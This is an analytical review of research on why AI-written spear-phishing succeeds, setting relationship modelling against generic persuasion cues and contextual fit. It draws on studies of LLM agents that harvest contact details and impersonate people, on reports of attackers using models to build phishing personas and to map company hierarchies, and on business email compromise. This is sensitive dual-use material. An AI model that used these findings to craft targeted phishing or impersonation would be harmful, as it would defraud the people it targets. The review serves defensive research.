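# Whether AI-written spear-phishing works by modelling relationships or by generic persuasion

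## Spear-phishing and the two questions in the dispute

Phishing is a fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone the reader has reason to trust, hoping that the reader will follow a link, open an attachment, hand over a password or send money. Most phishing goes out in bulk, with the same text for everybody. Cedarbaum (2023), in *Can Better Training Reduce the Success Rate of Phishing Attacks?*, describes spear-phishing as using the same techniques for the same ends, but with a message crafted for a particular person or small group. Both kinds need a pretext, which Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, define as the story behind the message, meaning the scenario, role or request that makes it look legitimate.

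Attackers used to have to read about each target and write to each one separately, so they tailored emails only for the few people worth the effort. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have removed most of that work. In an early demonstration, *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turn the Wikipedia articles on British Members of Parliament elected in 2019 into biographies, and generated a separate email for each of more than 600 members, drawing on the member's region, party and personal interests. Each email cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell estimated that generating a thousand such emails with Anthropic's Claude would have cost $10 and taken under two hours. But as Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Hazell did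 not try the emails on real recipients, so the study did not show whether they worked.

AI-written spear-phishing works, at least sometimes. Heiding and colleagues found that AI-written emails drew about as many clicks as emails by human experts, and Czybik and colleagues have since run a field experiment on around 7,700 people. The dispute is about why such emails work. The LLM may work out who the target deals with and answers to, or it may just be good at familiar persuasion techniques or at picking a subject that suits the target's job.

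### The stages of a campaign

A campaign run by an LLM has four stages that matter here: research, profile, choice of sender, and writing.

Research, or reconnaissance in security terms, means reading public information about the target, such as social media, personal websites and the employer's pages. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, an LLM agent did this by itself and typically stopped after two to five sources. The findings go into a profile, a short account of the person. The profile is important to the dispute because a later stage can copy whatever it states outright.

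Next, the message needs a sender. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how APT42, an Iranian government-backed hacking group, gave Google's Gemini a target's biography and used the model to devise a persona or scenario likely to get a response. This is good evidence of what attackers want from a model, but not evidence that the resulting persona made anyone click.

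The last stage is writing the email. When one system handles all four stages, no human has to look at the intermediate steps, and it becomes hard to tell afterwards whether a detail in the email came from a web page or the profile, or whether the model made it up.

### What a click rate measures

Most of the evidence in this field is click rates. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the click rate as the number of people who clicked divided by the number of people sent the email. Others divide by the number of emails delivered, and the difference can be large. If a company sends 1,000 test emails, the spam filter stops 400, and 60 people click, the click rate is 6% of emails sent but 10% of emails delivered.

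Dawkins and Jacobs warn that a click rate gives only "a single point of insight", because some phishing emails are much harder to recognize than others. A NIST slide on the agency's own research shows click rates from 3.2% to 49.3%. A click rate of 40% therefore means very little unless we know how often the same people would have clicked on a different email.

In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, each email carried a link unique to its recipient, and the system logged the time of the click and sent the person to a survey. A real attacker would still have had to break into the system after the click. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a click alone is often not enough to compromise a system, since modern security tools check links and block automatic downloads.

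The most important gap here is that a click does not show why the person clicked. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) asked each of 112 participants why they had or had not followed the link. The answers often contradicted one another, with the same cue putting one person off and drawing another in. Two emails could therefore have the same click rate for quite different reasons.

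Surveys can ask about reasons more directly, but they don't record actual clicks. Francia and colleagues showed simulated phishing emails to 180 working adults in the United States, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, and asked what they would do. Choosing "open the link" in such a survey indicates only click intention. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on LLM-written phishing, similarly argues that user studies often measure only whether people find a message credible or recognize it as phishing, which does not establish whether they would avoid doing what the attacker wants.

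### One employee, two questions

"Why did the email work?" can mean two things. The reader-side question is what in the message caused the click, and the model-side question is what the LLM represented when it wrote the message. Answering the first doesn't answer the second. If an email mentions the recipient's manager and she clicks, the mention may not have caused the click, and even if it did, the LLM may not understand how her office works.

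Take an invented employee, Ines, who pays suppliers at a water company. Her manager is Tomasz.

Suppose first that the profile explicitly states that Ines reports to Tomasz, and the LLM copies his name into the email. Ines may well click because of him. If she does, their relationship explains why she clicked, but what the LLM did needs hardly any explanation, because a mail-merge program could also have inserted his name.

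Now suppose that no page states the tie. A conference programme lists Ines in the payments team, an old press release names Tomasz as the head of that team, and the LLM infers the tie from the two. The email might be word for word the same as before, in which case Ines would react in the same way. Studying the email or Ines would therefore not show whether the model inferred the tie or found it stated. To tell, one has to know what information the model was given.

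A relationship can also shape an email without being mentioned in it. Having inferred that Ines reports to Tomasz, the LLM might choose a topic that his team has to deal with this month and never name him. Ines would see an email that suits her job. A researcher who searched the text for colleagues' names would find none and record no relationship, even though one shaped the whole message.

The opposite happens too. An LLM that knows nothing about anyone at the water company can invent a colleague with an ordinary name and a likely job title. Ines doesn't recognize the name, but the company is big, and she clicks because she thinks a colleague is asking. Here a relationship she believes in causes the click, even though the model represents none of her real relationships.

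This last case is common. Francia and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write their emails and gave it a real coworker's name only at the highest of four levels of information. In 1,178 of the 1,436 messages that participants assessed, the apparent sender was a named person other than that coworker. At the three lower levels, the model had no coworker's name, so it must have invented the people it named.

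### Where a relationship can enter

There are three places where information about relationships can get into an attack, and only one of them is the body of the email.

The sender's identity is the obvious one. An attacker can write in Tomasz's name or use lateral phishing, which means sending the message from a company account the attacker has already taken over. A lateral message can exploit a working relationship through its address alone, whatever the text contains. However, Francia and colleagues observe that a familiar name can look suspicious when the request or the channel doesn't suit the person.

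The text can carry a relationship without the sender having one, as when a stranger mentions Tomasz in passing.

People tend to forget that knowledge of relationships can also guide the choice of recipient. An attacker who learns that Ines pays whatever Tomasz approves has a reason to write to Ines rather than a colleague, even if the email shows no sign of that knowledge. Attackers seem to want such information. In the May 2026 edition of its threat tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who asked models for the detailed organizational hierarchies and outside business relationships of large companies, especially around finance, internal security and human resources. Google believes this helps them tailor messages to people with administrative privileges or access to sensitive data, which partly involves finding out who those people are.

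Experiments mostly don't test this third route. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers through flyers and university mailings, so no attacker had picked the participants for their position in an organization. If relationship modelling helps attackers mainly by showing them whom to write to, a study of this kind would not detect that benefit.

### Sorting the ingredients

Personalization means including details specific to the recipient in a message, whether or not they concern relationships. Contextual fit is how well the message's topic, request and channel match the recipient's work and routines. A generic persuasion cue is a feature, such as authority, urgency or reward, that can raise compliance even if the sender knows nothing about the recipient.

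A spear-phishing email might address Ines, a payments clerk, by name, mention a supplier's invoice, and set a deadline of noon. Her name is personalization, because it would be wrong in an email to anyone else. The invoice is contextual fit, because it would suit any payments clerk. The deadline is a generic cue, because it would put about as much pressure on a stranger as on Ines.

An email can therefore fit its recipients without being personalized. The same invoice email could suit five hundred payments clerks. A personalized email can also fit badly. One participant in the study by Francia and colleagues received a message about collecting lesson plans and objected that lesson plans were not part of their job. Dawkins and Jacobs use the term "premise alignment" for something close to contextual fit, and add that an email with strong alignment comes close to what people usually call spear-phishing.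 By that standard, a good deal of spear-phishing could succeed without any information about who knows whom.

Published categories often blur these distinctions. Heiding and colleagues grade personalization at three levels. Messages at the lowest level have little or no tailoring, those at the middle level use the recipient's field and place of work or study, and those at the highest level, "hyper-personalized", use the recipient's latest projects, specific interests, and collaborators or acquaintances. Because the highest level combines interests and relationships, either could explain why a hyper-personalized email does well.

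Emails that impersonate a manager are the hardest to classify, because the same text can be a generic cue in one office and relationship modelling in another. Dawkins and Jacobs list posing as a "friend, colleague, supervisor, authority figure" among the common tactics of phishing, next to limited-time offers and appeals for charity. (They use "cue" more broadly than this report does, to include giveaways such as spelling mistakes.) Grouping impersonation with those generic tactics seems right for an email that relies on rank, where any senior name would have worked, but wrong for one that works because it appears to come from Tomasz in particular, about a payment he really would ask Ines to make.

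### Cialdini's principles and the V-Triad

Two frameworks recur in this literature. The older is the set of six principles of persuasion in the psychologist Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*. Heiding and colleagues list them as consistency (people stick to what they have committed to), reciprocation (they return favours), social proof (they do what others are doing), authority, liking and scarcity. All six can work on a stranger, so they serve as the standard list of generic cues, although liking and authority are clearly stronger when the reader knows the apparent sender. *SoK* reports that LLM-written phishing often combines more of these principles than human-written phishing does, but this doesn't show which principle, if any, persuaded a reader.

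The other framework is the V-Triad of Arun Vishwanath, a phishing researcher. Heiding and colleagues, including Vishwanath, explained it in 2023 as credibility (the email looks legitimate), compatibility (it makes sense for this person to receive it) and customizability (the links and prompts behave as the user expects). Cedarbaum, who reviewed Vishwanath's book, gives the same three names, but takes customizability to mean signals that the email was made for its reader, for instance in the sender's name or subject line. The 2026 paper by Heiding and colleagues, also with Vishwanath, instead lists visibility, vulnerability and volatility. The first version is probably the one to use, because Cedarbaum confirms it from an independent reading of the book. Cedarbaum also found that the book rarely offers more than anecdotal accounts of its experiments. The triad was never meant to separate the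 explanations at issue here. Imitating a known sender counts towards credibility and imitating a work process counts towards compatibility, so an email that follows the triad closely could succeed for almost any reason.

### The three views

The rival explanations, in a sentence each, are these:

1. Relationship modelling: the emails work because the LLM reconstructs who the target works with and answers to, and uses this to settle who should write, to whom, and about what.
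2. Generic persuasion: the emails work because the LLM writes fluent text full of authority, urgency and reward, which would move almost anyone, and the personal details add little.
3. Contextual fit: the emails work because their topic and request suit the reader's job and interests, more or less regardless of whom they mention.

The first view requires more evidence than the other two. It is true only if relationships matter to the reader and the LLM represented them, rather than copying them from a profile or making them up. The other two views are mainly claims about the reader, and could be true even if the LLM had no representation of who Tomasz was.

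## The case for relationship modelling

The argument for relationship modelling begins with how people treat requests. Suppose Ines, the payments clerk at the water company, gets an email asking her to change a supplier's bank details. She will consider who is asking and whether that person would normally ask her for this. The request would make sense from the supplier or from Tomasz, her manager. If it came from a chemist in the water-testing lab, it would seem odd however polished the wording, and she would probably ring someone to check.

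Much of the information an attacker needs to model a target's relationships is public. Staff pages, conference programmes and social media show who holds which job and who works with whom. An LLM agent can read these sources and combine the details.

If all that is true, an email should work better the more accurately the LLM has reconstructed the target's relationships. Knowing that Ines and Tomasz are connected should help a little, and knowing that he is her manager and approves her payments should help more. An email that treated him as her junior should do badly. If generic persuasion explained the clicks instead, any senior-sounding name would work about as well as his.

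A model of relationships includes the names in a contact list, plus what each person is to the target and what they could plausibly ask for. There is very good evidence that people respond to names they know, but much weaker evidence that an attacker gains from knowing anything beyond the names.

### Who the message comes from

The classic test predates LLMs. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) reports a 2005 experiment on Indiana University students aged 18 to 24. The researchers crawled social network sites, built a database of tens of thousands of relationships, and matched it against the university's address book so that every target was a student there. Each student in the main group received an email that appeared to come from a friend, while a control group received the same message from an invented person with a university address.

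The link led to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university username and password. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the student entered valid details, which is a much stricter measure than click rate. The university's own login system checked the details, and no one stored them.

Summation's *social phishing … be very scared* (2007) reports that 349 of 487 students (72%) gave up their passwords when a phishing message seemed to come from a friend, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) when it came from a stranger.

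The emails differed only in their sender, which makes the comparison unusually clean. According to Schneier on Security's *Phishing Studies*, the body was one generic line followed by a link, with no deadline and no details about the student's life. The 56-percentage-point gap therefore came from the sender's name, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that personal details add little.

However, the experiment needed only a contact list. The crawler copied each friendship from the students' public pages, and the attack didn't depend on how the two friends had met or what they usually wrote to each other about. Any friend might have made the same request, so a richer model of the friendship could hardly have improved the attack. The result is strong evidence that relationships matter to readers, but it is no evidence either way on whether an attacker has to model them.

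Impersonating some friends may have worked better than impersonating others. Men gave up their passwords 68% of the time when the apparent friend was a woman and 53% of the time when the friend was a man. An attacker would gain something by choosing which friend to impersonate, although gender is only a superficial fact about a relationship.

Jagatic and colleagues also cite a study of 400 cadets at the West Point military academy, in which 80% followed a link about their grade report in an email from a fictitious colonel. Following a link is easier than handing over a password, so this figure isn't comparable with the 72%. But no cadet had any relationship with the colonel, and at a military academy his rank seems to have been enough to get most of them to follow the link.

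### Whether that person would ask

Any friend can ask Ines to look at a web page, but very few people can ask her to send a large sum to a new bank account, so an attacker who wants a payment has more reason to know who does what. In business email compromise, criminals pose as someone entitled to request a payment or sensitive records. An archived FBI page, *Business Email Compromise*, describes messages that seem to come from "a known source making a legitimate request", which is close to the first premise of the argument.

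The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise*, a public notice with figures up to May 2016, explains how the fraud works. In one version, criminals pose as a foreign supplier, often one the business has dealt with for years, and ask it to pay an invoice into a different account. In another, they hack or imitate a senior executive's email account and write to the employee who normally handles transfers. They may also break into an employee's personal mailbox and send payment requests to vendors in its contacts.

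The FBI found that these criminals could accurately identify the people and procedures a particular business used for transfers. The sums they asked for resembled the business's normal payments, and some emails coincided with the travel dates of the executive they imitated. The FBI therefore advised companies to be careful about posting job duties, hierarchies and out-of-office details online. The criminals were modelling relationships in the full sense, including choosing whom to write to, years before LLMs could help.

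Business email compromise is also lucrative. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The separate category of phishing and spoofing had 191,561 complaints and losses of $216 million, or about $1,100 each. At least part of the difference comes from asking companies for bank transfers, so it can't all be attributed to knowing who answers to whom. Complaints also leave out most failed attempts, so they can't give a success rate, and there is no comparison group of the same requests sent without knowledge of the relationships.

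The fraud also combines roles with generic pressure. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* describes criminals who use an executive's authority to make employees act quickly or secretly. An employee who pays might be responding to that particular boss, or to the pressure for speed and secrecy. In another scenario from the 2016 notice, the fraudster claims to be a lawyer handling a confidential matter, and this claim can work on someone who has never heard of the lawyer.

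Criminals who have broken into a mailbox can read the correspondence instead of reconstructing ties from public pages. The FBI said in the 2016 notice that it was largely unknown how criminals selected their victims.

Little of this evidence concerns AI specifically. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts AI-related losses from business email compromise at $30.3 million, about 1% of the total. This is almost certainly an undercount, because FBI analysts applied the label only when the complainant mentioned AI. Still, business email compromise is mainly evidence that human criminals find roles worth exploiting, and an LLM would have to match their knowledge of a company to exploit those roles in the same way.

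### Finding the ties

*When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song et al., 2024) tested how much of this knowledge LLM agents can collect. Given the names of ten leading universities, the agents looked for computer science professors and their contact details. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with tools to search the web and open pages, found 570 professors and the email addresses of 95.9% of them.

They then asked the agents to name the students in the laboratories of 50 of the professors. This test is more relevant here because professors and their students have a real working relationship with an obvious hierarchy. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than nine in ten of the students, and more than nine in ten of the names it returned were correct (recall and precision both above 0.9). GPT-4o without web access returned many wrong names, and its search-only version also did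 poorly, so an agent needed to open pages and follow links to do well.

These agents retrieved ties that someone had already published. Kim and colleagues took the student lists on the professors' own websites as the correct answers, so the agents only had to find the right page and copy it accurately. Finding it could still take some persistence. The GPT-4o agent tried links even when it was unclear where they led, while the Claude agent tended to stop searching and failed to get a list for 10% of the professors. Inferring an unpublished tie is a different ability and needs its own tests.

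Jagatic and colleagues collected ties in 2005 with ordinary web scripts. A script generally has to be written for a particular site's layout, whereas an LLM agent can handle a page it has never seen. Collecting details with an agent is also quick and cheap. Kim and colleagues spent an average of 9.1 seconds and 2.2 cents per person, and Czybik and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, put the cost of personalization at about 3 cents per email.

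An attacker who wants to pose as Tomasz also needs some idea of what Tomasz would say. Kim and colleagues had agents write social media posts in the names of 50 professors, and other LLMs judged whether each post seemed authentic. For posts recommending AI research, the judges accepted 93.9% from the GPT-4o agent with full web access and 75.5% from GPT-4o alone. When the posts claimed that LLMs were highly secure against misuse, which a computer scientist is less likely to believe, the figures fell to 73.5% and 40.8%. Public information made the impersonation more convincing and an out-of-character claim made it less so, which is consistent with the argument. But the judges were assessing the professors' public views, not what they might ask of a colleague.

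Professors are an easy case because universities publish so much about them. When Kim and colleagues later showed people emails based on their own addresses, up to 40.7% of the non-academic professionals said that nothing in a web-researched email matched them. Among the academics, the figure was at most 12.1% for any type of email. So for many employees outside universities, an agent may not find enough to reconstruct anything.

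### Whether knowing more deceives more people

The SpearSim experiment tested whether attackers do better when they know more about the target. Xu, Singh and Rajivan published it as a journal article, *Personalized persuasion* (2023), and Xu's doctoral dissertation, *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning* (2023), gives the full results.

Students worked in 28 groups of four, with one member of each group playing the attacker. The other three each played a fictional employee working through an inbox of real emails from the archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and did not know that the study was about phishing. Each attacker adapted prepared templates into nine emails, for a total of 252. Half of the attackers saw only each target's name, gender, location, birth date and education. The other half also saw details of each target's family,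 bank accounts, employer, position and coworkers.

The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about three times as high for emails from the better-informed attackers. Success meant that the recipient decided, within a role-play, to respond immediately or flag the email for follow-up, not that they clicked a link.

However, only some of the extra details concerned relationships. They included coworkers and a spouse, but also a job title and a bank. Xu compared emails by the kinds of information their writers reported using and found no significant differences, although some groups contained as few as six emails, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Naming the recipient made no significant difference either. Emails that mentioned Enron, the recipient's supposed employer, drew 15.9% more responses than those that didn't, but an employer's name doesn't reveal who works with whom.

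The choice of sender mattered far more. Compared with emails posing as a commercial company, the odds of success were about 13 times as high for those posing as a friend and 26 times as high for those posing as a coworker. Once Xu controlled for the type of sender, the advantage of the better-informed attackers shrank from about threefold to twofold and was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps the extra information helped mainly by suggesting a better person to impersonate. In the fake bank warnings, the less-informed attackers mostly posed as companies or automated notices, while the better-informed ones impersonated a wider range of senders, including friends and workplace acquaintances.

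This is the most encouraging result in SpearSim for the relationship view, but it is seriously confounded. The attackers chose their own senders, and their choice depended heavily on the template. Emails based on a job application had about eight times the odds of success of those based on a bank problem, and attackers in both groups usually sent the job applications as a friend or colleague, so either the sender or the template may have persuaded people. The analysis that included sender type left out the template, so the drop from threefold to twofold is only a rough guide.

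The recipients had no real colleagues in the game, only names on a character sheet, so "coworker" must have been effective because of the role rather than an existing bond. Xu suggests that better-informed attackers drew on theory of mind, the human ability to work out what other people think and feel. The experiment did not test that idea, and all the attackers were people, so it can't show that an LLM does anything similar. Fluency also mattered. Attackers whose first language was English succeeded with an average of 1.76 more of their nine emails than other attackers did.

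Kim and colleagues did use LLM agents to write the emails, but the 46.67% they call a click rate measures intention to click, not actual clicks. Sixty people read emails that the models had written for them and answered a Google survey about what they would do, and 28 said they would click. The abstract also describes the click rate as "boosted" by 46.67%, but that figure is the share who said they would click, not an increase.

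Each participant read seven emails, which varied in the model that wrote them, whether it could search the web, whether the email asked for login details, and whether the sender had to come from another institution. None of the comparisons added or removed a relationship while keeping the rest the same. Claude with web search reached 26.67% when it could choose any sender and 33.33% when the email asked the reader to update login details. The 46.67% came from emails whose sender was at a different institution from the reader.

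That result fits poorly with a simple version of the relationship view, under which emails that seem to come from a close colleague should work best. An outsider, such as a supplier or research partner, can also have a relationship with the reader. But Kim and colleagues attribute the result to people being less familiar with other organizations' email domains and so easier to deceive. If they are right, the emails succeeded because readers knew too little about the sender to notice a fake.

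The same survey does support the idea that people look at who is asking. When participants explained what had influenced their judgement of whether an email was phishing, 62.3% of responses mentioned information about the sender, compared with 39.7% for the email's purpose and 31.6% for details about the reader's expertise. However, the survey did not separate checking that an address looks genuine from the much harder judgement of whether its owner would make this request.

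### Right names in the wrong places

None of these experiments deliberately varied how accurate the ties were, but Jagatic and colleagues did so by accident. They had planned a third test in which a message sent among friends would appear to have been forwarded to another friend. A coding error kept the names from each recipient's real circle but mixed up the roles, so recipients got a message that was addressed to someone else and that they themselves had supposedly started.

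Of 260 recipients, 139 (53%) entered their passwords, compared with 72% for a plain message from a friend and 16% for one from a stranger. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the effect came from familiar names and some from getting the roles right. But the messages also differed in other ways, the researchers had chosen well-connected people as the apparent senders, and some recipients thought the emails were a virus. A proper test would keep the message fixed and change only the relationship between the recipient and the apparent sender.

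## The case for generic persuasion cues

More than half of the students who received the scrambled emails in the Indiana experiment entered their passwords, even though the emails were addressed to someone else. On the generic persuasion view, this happened because people who see a familiar-looking message with a link usually don't check whether the details make sense.

An email to Ines would then need only fluent text, a credible sender, a plausible reason for writing and mild pressure. These ingredients, several of them on Cialdini's list, work on most people, so an LLM can supply them without working out anything about Ines. Naming Tomasz may still help because an email that mentions a manager looks more like normal office email, but Ines doesn't consider whether Tomasz would really deal with this invoice.

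If AI-written spear-phishing works through generic persuasion cues, attackers who know about a target's real relationships should gain little from writing about them, and a good email sent to everybody should work almost as well as one written for a specific person.

### Attackers with access to a real mailbox

Lateral phishing is a useful test because the attacker already has most of what relationship modelling is supposed to provide. Someone who has taken over Tomasz's account can read his correspondence with Ines and see what he asks her for.

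In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied 113 million emails that employees of 92 organizations sent between April and October 2018. Using user reports and their own detector, they found 1,902 lateral phishing emails sent from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 of the organizations. They sorted the 180 incidents by how closely the topic suited the target and whether the text named anyone.

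| | Generic topic | Workplace topic | Topic specific to the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names nobody | 90 | 35 | 9 | 134 |
| Names the organization | 23 | 16 | 4 | 43 |
| Names the recipient | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 113 | 54 | 13 | 180 |

A workplace topic is one that would make sense at many organizations, such as an invoice. Only 13 of the 180 incidents (7%) had a topic that relied on details specific to the recipient or organization. Most emails used a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account as the pretext. The word "document" appears in 89 incidents, and all the phishing emails together used just 444 different common English words.

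Ho and colleagues estimate that 17 of the 154 attackers (11%) used these attacks to take over at least one more account at the same organization, for a total of at least 23 accounts. This is probably an underestimate, because they counted a takeover only if the newly hijacked account also sent phishing emails.

However, the median successful attacker compromised only one new account for every 542 colleagues targeted. Across all 154 attackers, there were 23 known successes among 41,740 colleagues reached, or about one in 1,800. Generic lateral phishing may be worthwhile mainly because another email costs almost nothing to send, rather than because the text is especially persuasive.

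Relationships still seem to have played some part in these attacks. Every email came from a real employee's account, though that may have meant little to many recipients, since 63 of the 154 attackers wrote mostly to people with no close tie to the employee or the organization. Another 39 wrote to the employee's colleagues in general. A further 44 seem to have chosen recipients because of their relationships with the employee, since they wrote to at least a third of the people the employee had emailed in the previous 30 days. When recipients replied, 27 attackers wrote back as the employee to reassure them. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers can do without relationships in the *text* of an email, but much weaker evidence that they can do without them in the sender's identity or the choice of recipients.

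Ho and colleagues did not compare the success of generic and targeted emails, and their 13 targeted incidents would hardly have been enough to do so. Their detector looked for emails with many recipients, so it would probably miss a single careful email to Ines.

Attackers may also have used generic text to save time. In 2018, an attacker had to read a mailbox and write each tailored email by hand, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the extra time may not have been worth it. They add that hundreds of individual emails might have set off a spam filter. An LLM can now personalize an email for a few cents, so the time constraint has mostly disappeared. Attackers' choices in 2018 are therefore weak evidence about how well tailored emails work.

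### Reasons and names that carry no information

The generic view also depends on people responding to signals that carry no information. The best-known evidence is Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a library copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard the empty reason that the experimenter had to make copies, and some heard that the experimenter was in a rush.

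When the favour was small, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. When it was large (the experimenter had more pages to copy than the other person), the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour if it comes with a reason, and start to think about the reason only when the favour takes some effort.

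These results are less reliable than their fame suggests. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each. Gelman's *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) combines the small and large favours and gets 37.5% agreement with no reason and 50% with the empty reason. That difference of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. For small favours alone, the difference is just over two standard errors, but this is one of many comparisons the experiment allowed.

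Attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two studies at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people, neither of which replicated it. In another study, people agreed less often when the asker's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick, so they must have been listening to the reason. Irrational Labs, a behavioural science consultancy, describes a later trial by Heino and colleagues in which teenagers received text reminders to wear an activity monitor. Adding a reason to the reminders made no reliable difference.

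Other uninformative phrases may work better. Irrational Labs also describes two field experiments in which Farley and colleagues told some people to feel free to say no. People presumably knew they could refuse, but agreement to fill in a questionnaire rose from 45% to 76%, and agreement to lend a phone rose from 45% to 95%. The researchers made these requests face to face, so the results may not carry over to email. The phrase also reduces pressure instead of adding it.

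Even taken at face value, the copying-machine result supports the generic view only for small favours, because the empty reason had no effect when the favour was large. Following a link is a small favour, but changing a supplier's bank details is a large one, and Ines could lose her job over it. Generic cues therefore explain clicks more plausibly than they explain payments.

A less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to phishing. Langer and colleagues took 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that about two thirds were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked them only to return it to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten who got it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got it in a less common form.

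Even the unusual versions got a 60% response, which supports the idea that people do what routine-looking messages ask. But the extra success of the usual form depended on what this group was used to. In a similar experiment with a meaningless questionnaire, doctors responded more often to a signed request (70%) than to an unsigned one (30%). With about ten people in each group, these figures are very rough, but they are as much evidence for contextual fit as for a cue that works on everybody.

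The recipient's own name is an even simpler signal, and marketers have tested it on a far larger scale. Sahni and colleagues' *Personalization in Email Marketing* (2018) reports randomized experiments with three companies and millions of recipients. In the main experiment, adding the recipient's name to the subject line raised the open rate from 9.05% to 10.80% and the rate of sales leads from 0.39% to 0.51%. The name gave no information about the product, so this is evidence that uninformative details can help, and much better evidence than the copying machine study.

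However, Sahni and colleagues favour the explanation that people put more effort into processing the rest of a message after seeing their own name. This is a problem for the generic view. If Ines reads an email more carefully because it has her name on it, she may also be more likely to notice that something is wrong with it.

Using people's names can also put them off. Temple University's *Professor Sunil Wattal measures the business value of personalization* (2012) describes an analysis of over 10 million advertising emails that one website sent to more than 600,000 customers. Customers responded negatively to personalized greetings, especially if they didn't know the firm well, but positively when the firm matched the products to them. The randomized experiments are probably the better guide to the average effect of a name, but a stranger who greets Ines by name may seem suspicious. In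 SpearSim, naming the recipient made no significant difference.

### Authority and urgency at work

Workplace phishing tests support the generic view more directly. Williams and colleagues' *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* (2018) analyses nine simulated spear-phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. The researchers rated each email for authority and urgency, and found that employees were more likely to click when an email had authority cues.

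For *Social Engineering and Organisational Dependencies in Phishing Attacks*, Taib and colleagues wrote five phishing emails and tested them on 56,000 staff at a multinational financial organization. The emails used three of Cialdini's principles, alone or in combination. Social proof worked best, followed by authority and then scarcity, the principle closest to urgency.

Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues (2016), in *Breaching the Human Firewall*, compared the same three principles by asking people how safe it was to click on links in genuine, phishing and spear-phishing emails, and found authority the most effective. The principles' order of effectiveness therefore isn't fixed. This is evidence against a single formula that works everywhere, but not against the weaker claim that such cues generally help.

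The two field studies tested huge numbers of employees but few different emails, nine in one study and five in the other, so they are less conclusive about cues than they look. If the emails with authority cues also happened to be about things that employees deal with every day, the topic could have produced some of the clicks. Sending the same nine emails to another 62,000 people at the same organization wouldn't separate the two effects.

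An appeal to authority is not always generic. A rating of "authority present" covers both an email that relies on rank alone, like the one from the fictitious colonel at West Point, and an email in the name of a director the employees actually report to.

### Tailored and untailored political messages

The largest experiments comparing tailored with untailored LLM text are about politics. In 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts gave OpenAI's GPT-4 demographic and political information about some of their 8,587 participants and had it write messages to persuade each of them on political issues. The University of Oxford (2024) reported that GPT-4's messages were broadly persuasive, but that the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the untailored ones.

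Hackenburg offered two explanations. Tailoring a text to its reader may not be very effective, or GPT-4 may have been unable to do it well in this set-up. Only the first supports the generic view. If the second is correct, the information about readers was valuable but GPT-4 did not use it well, and newer models could do better.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the following year, had a similar result. In it, 19 LLMs discussed political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, who rated their agreement with a series of statements before and after. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. One added the participant's initial view and reasons to the prompt, and the other two also used personal data to train the model or select its replies. On average, personalization moved people's opinions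 by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of the studies added more than one point.

By comparison, telling the LLM to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. This fits the claim that personal details add little, but it counts against the idea that LLMs succeed through psychological technique. Two of the techniques that Hackenburg and colleagues took from persuasion research, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

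The comparison may also understate what personalization can do. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so even an LLM with no personal data could respond to what the participant said. A phishing email usually has to work the first time, before its writer can learn anything from the reader's replies.

Argyle et al. (2025) tested messages on controversial political issues in the United States and again found that tailored ones were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

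Other experiments favour tailoring. In Salvi and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. Without the information, they were 21.3% higher, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 suggests the information raised GPT-4's odds by about half. But both figures are comparisons with human debaters, and the confidence interval around the first is very wide (26.3% to 161.4%), so the benefit of the information is quite uncertain.

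The effect of tailoring can also depend on what else is in the message. *Tailored Truths* (2025) compared several kinds of LLM debater. One that only personalized its arguments did worse than a plain one, and one that used made-up statistics did about as well as the plain one, but one that combined personalization with made-up statistics did best. MIT News describes a study in which matching political ads to a single attribute of the audience, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the ad expected to work best.

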